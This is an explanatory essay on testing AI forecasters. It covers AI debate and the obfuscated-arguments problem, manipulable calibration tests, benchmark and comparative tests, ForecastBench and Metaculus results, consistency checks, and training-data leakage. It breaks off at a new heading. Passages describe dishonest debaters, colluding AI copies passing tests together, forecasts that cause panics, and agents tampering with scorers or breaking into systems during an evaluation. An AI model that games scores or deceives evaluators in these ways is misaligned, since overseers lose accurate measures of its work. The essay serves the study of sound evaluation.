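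### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed this as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they continue until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE this way.

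Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. Suppose it claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime when the number is actually the product of two large primes. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one would mean learning where the factor is, so an honest opponent can only guess. Its chance of choosing correctly is one in ten in each round, so the chance that it is still following the false claim after three rounds is one in a thousand.

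Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and report that it arose naturally in earlier experiments by Beth Barnes. A forecaster could create the same problem with a weather model that has thousands of parts. A rival might know from the model's poor record that something was wrong with it, but be unable to say what.

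*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the argument in full. The opponent can then check every step and point out a wrong one, and the judge needs to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the task alone would take, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But many arguments are too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

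Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the shorter, branching debates but change the opponent's job. One debater, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and labels its probability too high, too low or about right. If it correctly identifies the direction of an error, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error. The prover next divides the chosen claim, and human judgement settles the last round.

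In the factoring example, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and reports that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can do better only if it has some information about which claim is false.

The estimator doesn't know which claims are true, but it chooses probabilities that the prover can't exploit. The proof constructs these probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the prover's strategy until the prover can't distinguish them from the truth, in the sense of Dwork and colleagues' outcome indistinguishability. An ignorant forecaster could use the same method to pass a forecast test, but in this debate it keeps a dishonest prover from winning with an argument that neither side understands.

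The estimator therefore needs more computing power than the prover. In the theorem, the size of the estimator's calculation grows with q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts into which the prover divides each claim. Dividing claims into ten parts instead of three makes this factor about seven million times larger. The estimator also has to run the prover's strategy many times. The office's own computer couldn't act as the estimator against the cluster, so the office would need a rival system of at least similar size.

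An honest prover also has to find an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on any of its parts. An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

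If every argument the prover can find is unstable, the prover loses even when its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Their July 2026 revision defines stability differently from an earlier version and corrects an error in that version's main theorem.

The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be very small. With d levels of division, it is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one in four million. To keep a dishonest prover's extra gains below that amount, the estimator's computing must grow by a factor of more than 10¹³. The method is therefore most promising for short debates about claims with plenty of independent evidence.

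A rival may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* extends interactive proofs with a single prover to calculations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement. But the prover can prove only what follows from those answers, so it can't prove that it will rain tomorrow, because no judge can know that today.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The first debate experiment, in *AI safety via debate*, used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that had learned to recognise a digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

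*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested human judges on difficult questions about stories they hadn't read. Human debaters who had read the stories argued for different answers and could show the judges short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the debaters with language models. Without help, weaker models acting as judges got 48% of the answers right and human judges got 60%. After debates, these figures rose to 76% and 88%.

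In all three experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and the judge could trust the pixels or quotations they revealed. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried tasks in which the judge had the same information but was a weaker model. Debate still worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone. This is discouraging for the weather office, whose main disadvantage is in computing power and skill.

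Judges may also respond to the way a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests this by giving AI debaters two sets of instructions. One fixes the evidence, the claims and the conclusion, and the other controls only how the debater connects them. If changing only the second set changes a judge's decision, better evidence can't be the cause. A forecaster that is much better than its judge at arguing could exploit this effect in every debate.

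In the experiments from 2018 to 2024, the researchers also knew the answers already, so they could count the judge's mistakes. In a debate about tomorrow's rain, nobody knows the right probability, even afterwards. The office could find out whether debates improve its forecasts only by comparing a long series of forecasts with the weather that followed.

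## Tests that assume nothing about the faker's computing power

The weather office can test a forecaster with unlimited computing power if it checks only whether the forecaster does better than the almanac. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to this test. The theorem covers tests that pass an honest expert whatever the true probabilities are, and this one fails an honest expert who agrees with the almanac.

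### Beating a benchmark

Before the test, the office publishes a *benchmark*, a rule that gives a probability of rain for each day and may use the weather so far. Each day, the office divides the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual weather by the probability that the benchmark gave it. The score R is the product of these ratios. If the benchmark gives rain a probability of 50% and the forecaster gives it 70%, rain multiplies R by 1.4 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.6. The forecaster passes when R reaches a threshold K. If K is 1,000, a forecaster that passes has given the full weather record at least 1,000 times the probability that the benchmark gave it.

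Suppose the benchmark is correct, so that rain really has probability b when the benchmark says b. If the forecaster announces f, the expected change in R is a multiplication by

b · f/b + (1 − b) · (1 − f)/(1 − b) = f + (1 − f) = 1.

So R starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, whatever the forecaster announces. Since R is never negative, the probability that it is K or more is at most 1/K, or its expected value would exceed 1. The limit holds even if the office checks R every day and passes the forecaster the first time it reaches K. If the forecaster copied the benchmark from that day on, R would stay at its passing value, so the same limit applies.

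The proof doesn't depend on the forecaster's method, so more computing power doesn't improve the forecaster's chance of beating the benchmark. But the benchmark has to be correct given everything the forecaster knows. For example, a forecaster who already knows whether it will rain tomorrow can beat any benchmark that gives rain a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

R is also the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1, follows the forecasts and bets at the benchmark's odds. When the odds are fair, no betting system makes money on average.

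A faker can still pass by luck. Against a 50% benchmark, it can guess the first ten outcomes by tossing a coin, announce each guess with 100% confidence, and announce 50% from then on. Each correct guess doubles R, and the faker passes if all ten are correct, which has probability 1/1,024 whatever the weather does. If a developer entered 1,024 systems, one for each possible sequence of ten outcomes, one of them would be certain to pass, so the office has to limit the number of entries or raise K.

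The high threshold also defeats the trick in Pomatto's example of excluding one possible sequence. With twenty outcomes, that trick beats the benchmark by only about one part in a million.

### How long an honest expert needs

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% on some days and 30% on others, and an expert knows which days are which. Measured in doublings of R, or bits, the expert's average gain per day against a 50% benchmark is

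0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.12.

A threshold of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the expert reaches it in about 84 days on average, or slightly more because the last step usually overshoots. The time varies a lot with luck, so if the office fixes the length in advance, it needs a test of about 200 days to give this expert a 95% chance of passing.

| True chances of rain | Average gain per day, in bits | Average days to reach 1,000 | Average days to reach 1,000,000 |
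|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 38 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.12 | 84 | 168 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.029 | 343 | 686 |
| 55% or 45% | 0.0072 | 1,379 | 2,758 |
| Always 50% | 0 | never | never |

The last row shows the test's drawback. If the benchmark is right, an honest expert agrees with it, so R stays at 1 and the expert fails. An expert who knows only a little more than the benchmark can pass, but it may take years.

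If the benchmark is poor, a forecaster can pass with very little knowledge. Suppose it rains at random on 70% of days and the benchmark forecast is 50%. A forecaster who starts out ignorant and estimates the chance of rain by counting wet days reaches 1,000 after about 110 days. A pass is therefore evidence that the forecaster found something the benchmark missed, but it may have been easy to find.

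Olszewski and Sandroni construct a finite test that rejects a theory at once unless the average squared distance of its forecasts from 50% is above some minimum on every sequence possible under the theory. Forecasts of 70% and 30%, for example, have an average squared distance of 0.04. If the test is long enough, it passes an expert with high probability whenever the true process meets this condition. They also prove that every faker will probably fail on some process that meets the condition.

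That process can be very simple. The faker would almost certainly fail if the weather were coin tosses, so there is at least one sequence on which it almost certainly fails. A process that always produces that sequence easily meets the condition, because its true probabilities are all 0% or 100%.

### A tester with beliefs of its own

The office may already have some idea of how nature behaves. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) gives the tester a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each process that nature might follow. The tester updates these probabilities as it observes the weather and uses the resulting forecasts as the benchmark. The test uses an infinite record. The forecaster passes if R eventually stays above 1 and the squared differences between its forecasts and the tester's add up to infinity.

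Without the requirement to keep disagreeing, the test would be easy to fake. A faker could announce 60% on the first day, when the tester says 50%. If it rained, R would rise to 1.2, and the faker could keep it there by copying the tester forever.

Continued disagreement hurts a forecaster who knows no more than the tester. Stewart's proof shows that on a day when the two forecasts differ by δ, the expected value of √R is multiplied by at most √(1 − δ²). After 1,000 days with differences of ten percentage points, it is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so the chance that R is above 1 is less than 0.7%. If the tester's prior correctly describes how nature chooses its process, this chance falls to zero over an endless record, even if the faker knows the prior and has unlimited computing power.

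An honest expert fails if the tester's own forecasts approach the true probabilities too quickly. Stewart argues that this does little harm, because a tester who learns that fast hardly needs an expert.

But the test can take extremely long when the tester learns at an ordinary speed. Suppose each day's weather is the toss of a coin whose bias the office doesn't know, and the office considers every bias equally likely. After t days, w of them wet, its forecast probability of a wet day is (w + 1)/(t + 2). Stewart proves that an expert who knows the bias eventually passes. But if the coin is fair, the expert's score grows only roughly as √(2t/π), so it would take about 1.6 million days, or 4,300 years, to reach 1,000.

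The prior may also be wrong. Stewart shows that the processes on which an honest expert might fail form a topologically small set, so each one has other processes arbitrarily close to it on which the expert passes. This is only partly reassuring because, as Stewart also points out, every prior gives all its probability to some set that is small in this sense. The processes the office should worry about could all be in such a set.

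### Which sets of theories are testable

A tester may know that nature follows one of a limited set of processes but not how likely each one is. The set is *testable* if, for every ε above zero, there is a finite test that true experts pass with probability at least 1 − ε and that each faker passes with probability at most ε under at least one process in the set. Pomatto proves that a set is testable exactly when, for any desired accuracy, some weighted average of its processes can be distinguished that accurately from every process in the set. The test uses this average as its benchmark. A forecaster passes if its theory belongs to the set and gives the record a higher probability than the benchmark does.

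For example, suppose the office knows that the chance of rain is always either 70% or 30%, but not which days have which chance. If a fair coin toss determined each day's chance, the overall chance of rain would always be 50%. The average of all the possible patterns of 70% and 30% days is therefore a series of fair coin tosses.

In a 90-day test, an expert who knows the pattern beats the 50% benchmark about 97% of the time. If the weather were decided by coin tosses, a forecaster who could announce only 70% or 30% would beat the benchmark about 2% of the time. So a faker's chance of passing, averaged over all patterns, is about 2%, and on at least one pattern its chance is no higher than that average. A threshold of 1 is enough because the rule about permitted forecasts prevents the faker from ruling out any sequence.

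Coins of unknown bias form a testable set, and so do Markov processes, in which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's weather. The set of all processes isn't testable, because any average of processes is also a process. Pomatto also rules out any set made up of a first guess and other processes within a fixed statistical distance of it. Any average of these processes stays too close to the first guess for even an endless record to separate the two reliably. The economists Hansen and Sargent use sets like these to allow for errors in a model.

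Pomatto proves that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing true experts, no test can give fakers a lower guaranteed chance of passing than a suitable test based on R. To reduce that chance further, the office has to collect more data or assume more about nature. If it assumes too much, it will reject an expert whose true theory lies outside the set.

An expert may also need time to learn. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about later frequencies. The paper shows that an expert who knows the process passes this test and that an uninformed one can't manipulate it. The test works for processes that an observer can learn from data, including the standard models in statistics, but not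 for unrestricted theories.

### Checking rivals against each other

With a second forecaster, the office doesn't need a benchmark. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, which groups the days by the pair of forecasts made. On the days when one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%, the frequency of rain can't match both. If such days keep occurring, at least one forecaster fails the test.

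An informed forecaster passes with probability 1 on an endless record, whatever its rivals do. When an informed forecaster takes part, a faker can pass only if its forecasts eventually stay close to the true probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart show that any faking strategy achieves this on only a topologically small set of processes.

Even if every forecaster is a faker, a slightly stricter version of the test prevents two of them from both passing, except on a small set of weather sequences. But this version can fail an honest expert. Suppose the office rounds forecasts into bands, with one band ending just below 10% and the next starting at 10%. If the true probabilities rise towards 10% without reaching it, the expert always announces the lower band while the frequency of rain settles at exactly 10%.

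The fakers also have to make their random choices independently. Fakers who share these choices can act as one forecaster and pass together, and two copies of the same AI system could do this without communicating. Feinberg and Stewart add that a faker who knows the strategies of uninformed rivals can find a strategy that passes on every sequence. A system with enough computing power to simulate its rivals might know their strategies.

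Cross-calibration also needs a lot of data. With ten bands for each forecaster, there are 100 pairs of bands, so a three-year record has an average of about 11 days per pair. Distinguishing a 40% chance from a 30% chance with 95% reliability takes about 240 days for a single pair.

### Choosing the better of two forecasters

The office can use the whole record by multiplying the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual weather and choosing the forecaster with the larger product. This is the benchmark test with one forecaster as the other's benchmark. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) studies it when one of the two forecasters is informed. If the informed forecaster's probabilities are correct, a rival who differs from them by ten percentage points on 1,000 days gets the larger product less than 0.7% of the time, by the same calculation as in Stewart's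 test.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the test can reach any desired accuracy in a fixed time without prior knowledge of nature, unless the faker's forecasts are close to the informed forecaster's on all but a limited number of days. An office that followed such a faker by mistake would lose little.

In the game behind Sandroni's theorem, if nature picks a process at random, a lone faker can pass by reporting the average of the possible processes. But a rival forecaster that knows which process nature picked makes better forecasts than the average, and the faker can't match them.

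All this depends on one of the forecasters being informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a fair coin for which one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but the test should prefer the one who says 60%. It takes only about 14 tosses on average for the results to be 1,000 times likelier under the 60% forecasts than under the 10% forecasts. Even an overwhelming win may therefore show only that the loser was worse.

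Olszewski and Sandroni replied in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (2009). Two cooperating fakers illustrate the difficulty. If a finite test has to pass every informed forecaster, whatever the other forecaster announces, it must pass two informed forecasters who announce the same probabilities. Two fakers who agree to announce identical forecasts are therefore in the same position as a single forecaster, and Sandroni's argument gives them a strategy with which both will probably pass. The office can't learn from such a test whether it has any expert. The proofs with competing provers similarly need to assume that at least one prover is honest.

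A more cautious test, from *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017), may leave the comparison between two forecasters undecided after an infinite record. It never prefers a rival to a forecaster whose probabilities are correct, but it sometimes reaches no decision even when one forecaster is informed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that such indecision is unavoidable for some pairs of forecasters.

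### A contract for experts who can learn

The office could also offer a contract and see who accepts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can gather useful information, rather than someone who already has it. The following example uses the paper's probabilities with invented prices.

A town is in either a wet season, with a 75% chance of rain on any day, or a dry season, with a 25% chance. An expert can pay $5 for a measurement that identifies the season correctly three times out of four, and a charlatan can't take the measurement. The office pays $45 to anyone who accepts the contract. In return, the forecaster names the outcome it considers less likely, rain or no rain, and pays $100 if that outcome occurs. The table shows what happens if the forecaster initially considers both seasons equally likely.

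| | Charlatan | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying the penalty | 50% | 37.5% |
| Expected penalty | $50.00 | $37.50 |
| Cost of the measurement | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| Expected profit | −$5.00 | $2.50 |

Experts with other beliefs accept too. If they are at least 60% sure of the season, they can skip the measurement and face at most a 45% risk of the penalty, so they don't lose money on average. If they are less sure, they take the measurement and make $2.50.

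A charlatan who is 70% sure of the season also accepts, since the expected penalty is only $40. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and repel every charlatan. After taking the measurement, an expert holds a belief that some charlatan could also hold, so a contract that made charlatans lose money at every possible belief would make the expert lose money too. They also show that if experts can't learn anything new, every charlatan will accept any contract that all experts accept.

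To set the payment and the penalty, the office needs to know roughly how much the measurement costs and how much it helps. The contract also depends on the forecaster caring only about its average profit. Computing power helps a charlatan only if a calculation can replace the measurement. The contract can still work if charlatans learn a little, as long as experts can reduce their risk sufficiently more than charlatans can.

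### When the benchmark misses a pattern that a computer could find

A weak tester can only use a benchmark it can calculate, so a faster forecaster may find patterns the benchmark leaves out. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one that looks like coin tosses. Cryptographers assume that no efficient program can tell a good generator's output from real coin tosses. Suppose such a generator produces the outcomes from a secret 80-bit seed. The forecaster knows the generator's program but not the seed, and the tester uses a 50% benchmark.

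Against a forecaster with little computing power, the benchmark works almost as well as it would for real coin tosses. If an efficient forecaster reached a score of 1,000 noticeably more often than once in 1,000 tests, the office could use the forecaster's success rate to distinguish the generator from coin tosses, which would contradict the assumption.

The cluster from the earlier examples can try every seed. It announces 50% for 90 days, by which time the chance that any wrong seed still fits the record is about one in 1,000. At 1,000 operations per seed, the search takes the cluster about 34 hours, while the office's computer would need almost four billion years. The cluster then gives each day's outcome a probability of 99.9% and passes the test ten days later.

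This doesn't contradict the 1/K limit, because the benchmark is wrong. The seed determines every outcome, and a 50% forecast is sensible only for someone who can't find the seed. To rely on the limit, the office must assume that the outcomes are truly random or that the forecaster can't complete the search. The second assumption is a hardness assumption like those behind the factoring test.

The same problem can affect the office's own random choices. If software uses a short seed to pick which towns to check, a powerful forecaster could work out the seed from earlier choices and predict the later ones. The office can avoid this by tossing real coins.

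### Does computing the answer count as knowing it?

Once the record has revealed the seed, nature's probabilities are 0% or 100%, and the cluster's forecasts are almost exactly those of an informed forecaster. The cluster used its computing power to study the outcomes rather than the testing program. Someone who had never heard of the test could use its forecasts just as well to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but a faker who passes a calibration test by hedging gives that person no help. Judged by the usefulness of its forecasts, the cluster has gained knowledge and isn't faking.

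The cluster learned something new, even though the generator's program and the first 90 outcomes already determined the rest. Calculating a digit of π likewise gives someone an answer they didn't have before. Someone who can't calculate the billionth digit doesn't know it in any useful sense, so 10% is a reasonable forecast for that person. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. Under that theory, anyone who knows the definition of π should give each correct digit a probability of 100%, because the digits follow from the definition by logic. If the benchmark gives each digit a 10% chance, a forecaster who can calculate π reaches a score of 1,000 after three digits.

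It makes sense to count a computed answer as knowledge, but only of the thing computed. Predicting the digits of π or recovering a seed doesn't show that a system understands the weather. The score R doesn't distinguish a forecaster who understands the atmosphere from one who found a pattern in the rain gauge's software. The definition of expertise as an ability to learn has the same limitation, because if a calculation can replace the measurement, a charlatan can become an expert under it by buying enough computing power.

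The office can reduce the advantage of computing power by using a stronger benchmark. It could ask another company with a similar cluster to forecast from the same public record and publish each forecast before the forecaster being tested announces its own. A forecaster would probably need better data or a better method to beat that benchmark by a factor of 1,000.

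## Reading a pass by a real AI forecaster

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, and from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Both collect forecasts before the answers are known and score them later with simple arithmetic.

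### Results against people

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from data series such as share prices. Its scoring starts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. ForecastBench then adjusts the scores for question difficulty, because forecasters answer different questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, uses a version of the scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

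The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gave superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests, an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best AI model then scored 0.101. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data are consistent with these systems being as good as superforecasters, but don't prove that they are.

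The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are competing with a human record that is no longer updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute that runs ForecastBench lists the same problem among its caveats. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who points out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will match the human score by chance.

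Metaculus runs a live comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, which pit a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) against a team of the ten best bots. In the table, a score of zero would mean a tie, and negative scores mean the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
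| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. In Metaculus's spring analysis, the bot team averaged −2.51 on 63 such questions. Multiplied across those questions, the Pros' probabilities for the actual outcomes were about five times the bots'. The weather office required a factor of 1,000 to pass a forecaster. Across all 99 shared questions, the margin of error for the average score was about 3.6 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

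On 5 September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars of computing and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Liang didn't need his own data centre, though the underlying language models cost far more to train.

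The cup had hundreds of entrants, but its human forecasters aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares earlier cup results to exhibition matches. Those results show that AI forecasters are strong competitors, but not that they are better than the best people.

### What protects these tests

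None of these tests relies on a hardness assumption. The questions contain no planted factoring problems, and a fast factoring algorithm wouldn't help anyone predict an election. In early December 2026, TheZvi reported in *AI #197* that US agencies and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The forecasting results aren't weakened by whatever prompted this.

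The tests rely on the answers being unknown, which Metaculus (2026) gives as the reason FutureEval resists contamination from training data. Comparing the forecaster with people also helps, because Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover tests that require a forecaster to beat a benchmark.

But a tie is much easier to fake than a win, because a bot can match public human forecasts by copying them. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts for this reason. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that many other comparisons use questions from public platforms, where people may have been posting predictions for years. A system that copied the market price on every question would match the market without doing any forecasting.

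### Looking for contradictions

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040, but a tester can ask logically related questions now and look for contradictions in the answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for systems whose answers people can't check directly. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower number means that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

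The table shows how often two older OpenAI models broke such rules badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Some quantities, such as the 100-metre record, can only move one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
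| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Even a forecaster much better than its tester can give contradictory forecasts. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position makes no difference to the game, but they found that it could change Leela's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. Such large errors were rare, and a search designed to find them turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling did.

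Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and measured every contradiction in the same unit, the profit that a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor who sells it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues use a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit in dollars is

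V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 4 cents for 60% and 60%, and 1 cent for 50% and 60%, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing. Errors near 0% or 100% are more serious, so it is almost 6 cents for 89% and 1%, even though their total is also only ten points from 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

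Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 for negation. On questions generated from news articles, these fell to 0.71 and −0.36. Part of the correlation arises because more capable models tend to do better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

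A forecaster that has no information about the weather can pass all these checks by making up one complete future and answering from it. If that future has a dry Monday and a wet Tuesday, the forecaster gives rain a 0% chance on Monday, 100% on Tuesday, 0% on both days and 100% on at least one. These answers can't contradict each other because they all describe the same future. To seem less certain, the forecaster can make up 1,000 futures and report how often each event happens in them. It has to understand the questions well enough to recognise a paraphrase, but it needs very little computing power.

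A forecaster can pass these checks without being accurate, because they compare its forecasts only with one another. Any probability distribution obeys the rules of probability, even one that has nothing to do with the real world. A failed check is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, but no one can measure the forecasts' accuracy until the outcomes are known.

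Conditional questions are harder to score because nobody learns what would have followed from an event that didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Good results on ForecastBench therefore don't show how well a system can predict the effects of a policy.

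### Answers that leak

In the mathematical model, the forecaster hasn't seen the outcomes. This assumption often fails in *backtests*, where testers ask an AI system about past events as if they were still in the future. Developers like backtests because they give results at once, but the system may have read the answers during training.

Even a little leaked information about the outcome can remove much of a forecast's error. Suppose an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. More generally, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that if a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, it removes w(2 − w) of the honest Brier score.

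The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy before and after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still failed. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months, so its accuracy declines over time even without a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest data alone, in any amount, cannot distinguish this effect from leakage.

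A tester can separate leaked outcomes from legitimate knowledge by checking whether accuracy drops suddenly after the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5 when they compared its forecasts with ones that related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 Brier points larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after. A comparison with other companies' models showed no significant drop for GPT-5.5 or three other models, but it could have missed smaller leaks.

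A question can also reveal its own answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester could only know the answer already if she had died, which makes it no. Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 favours US politics because of the attack on the US Capitol on that date in 2021.

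Telling a model to ignore what it learned after the forecast date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell when they learned something. The paper proposes splitting the model's explanation into separate claims and checking whether each was known on the forecast date. This can catch a leaked fact that appears in the explanation, but a forecaster could leave it out.

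Asking about the future removes most of these problems, but an answer can exist before it is officially published. A carmaker knows how many cars it delivered last quarter before it announces the figure, so a forecaster with access to the company's files wouldn't need to predict it.

### Changing the outcome or the score

A forecast can also change what it predicts. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the AI forecasting company Mantic says that customers already trade on its forecasts and that this probably has a small effect on markets.

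Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster announces 20%, but a 90% chance if it announces 90%, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A forecaster that only minimizes this score would therefore announce 90% and cause the panic. Fluri and colleagues note that their consistency checks don't handle such cases, because several forecasts can be self-fulfilling.

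The office can test for influence by keeping a random half of the forecasts secret until the outcomes are known. If the system is more accurate on the published half, its forecasts are probably affecting events.

A forecaster can also interfere with the scoring without influencing events, for example by changing a recorded forecast after the outcome or altering the program that calculates the result. For a capable system, this may be easier than predicting the events or solving the game behind Sandroni's theorem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published reports in June and August 2026 that give testers reason to take this risk seriously. The August report covers AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

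### Diagnosing one pass

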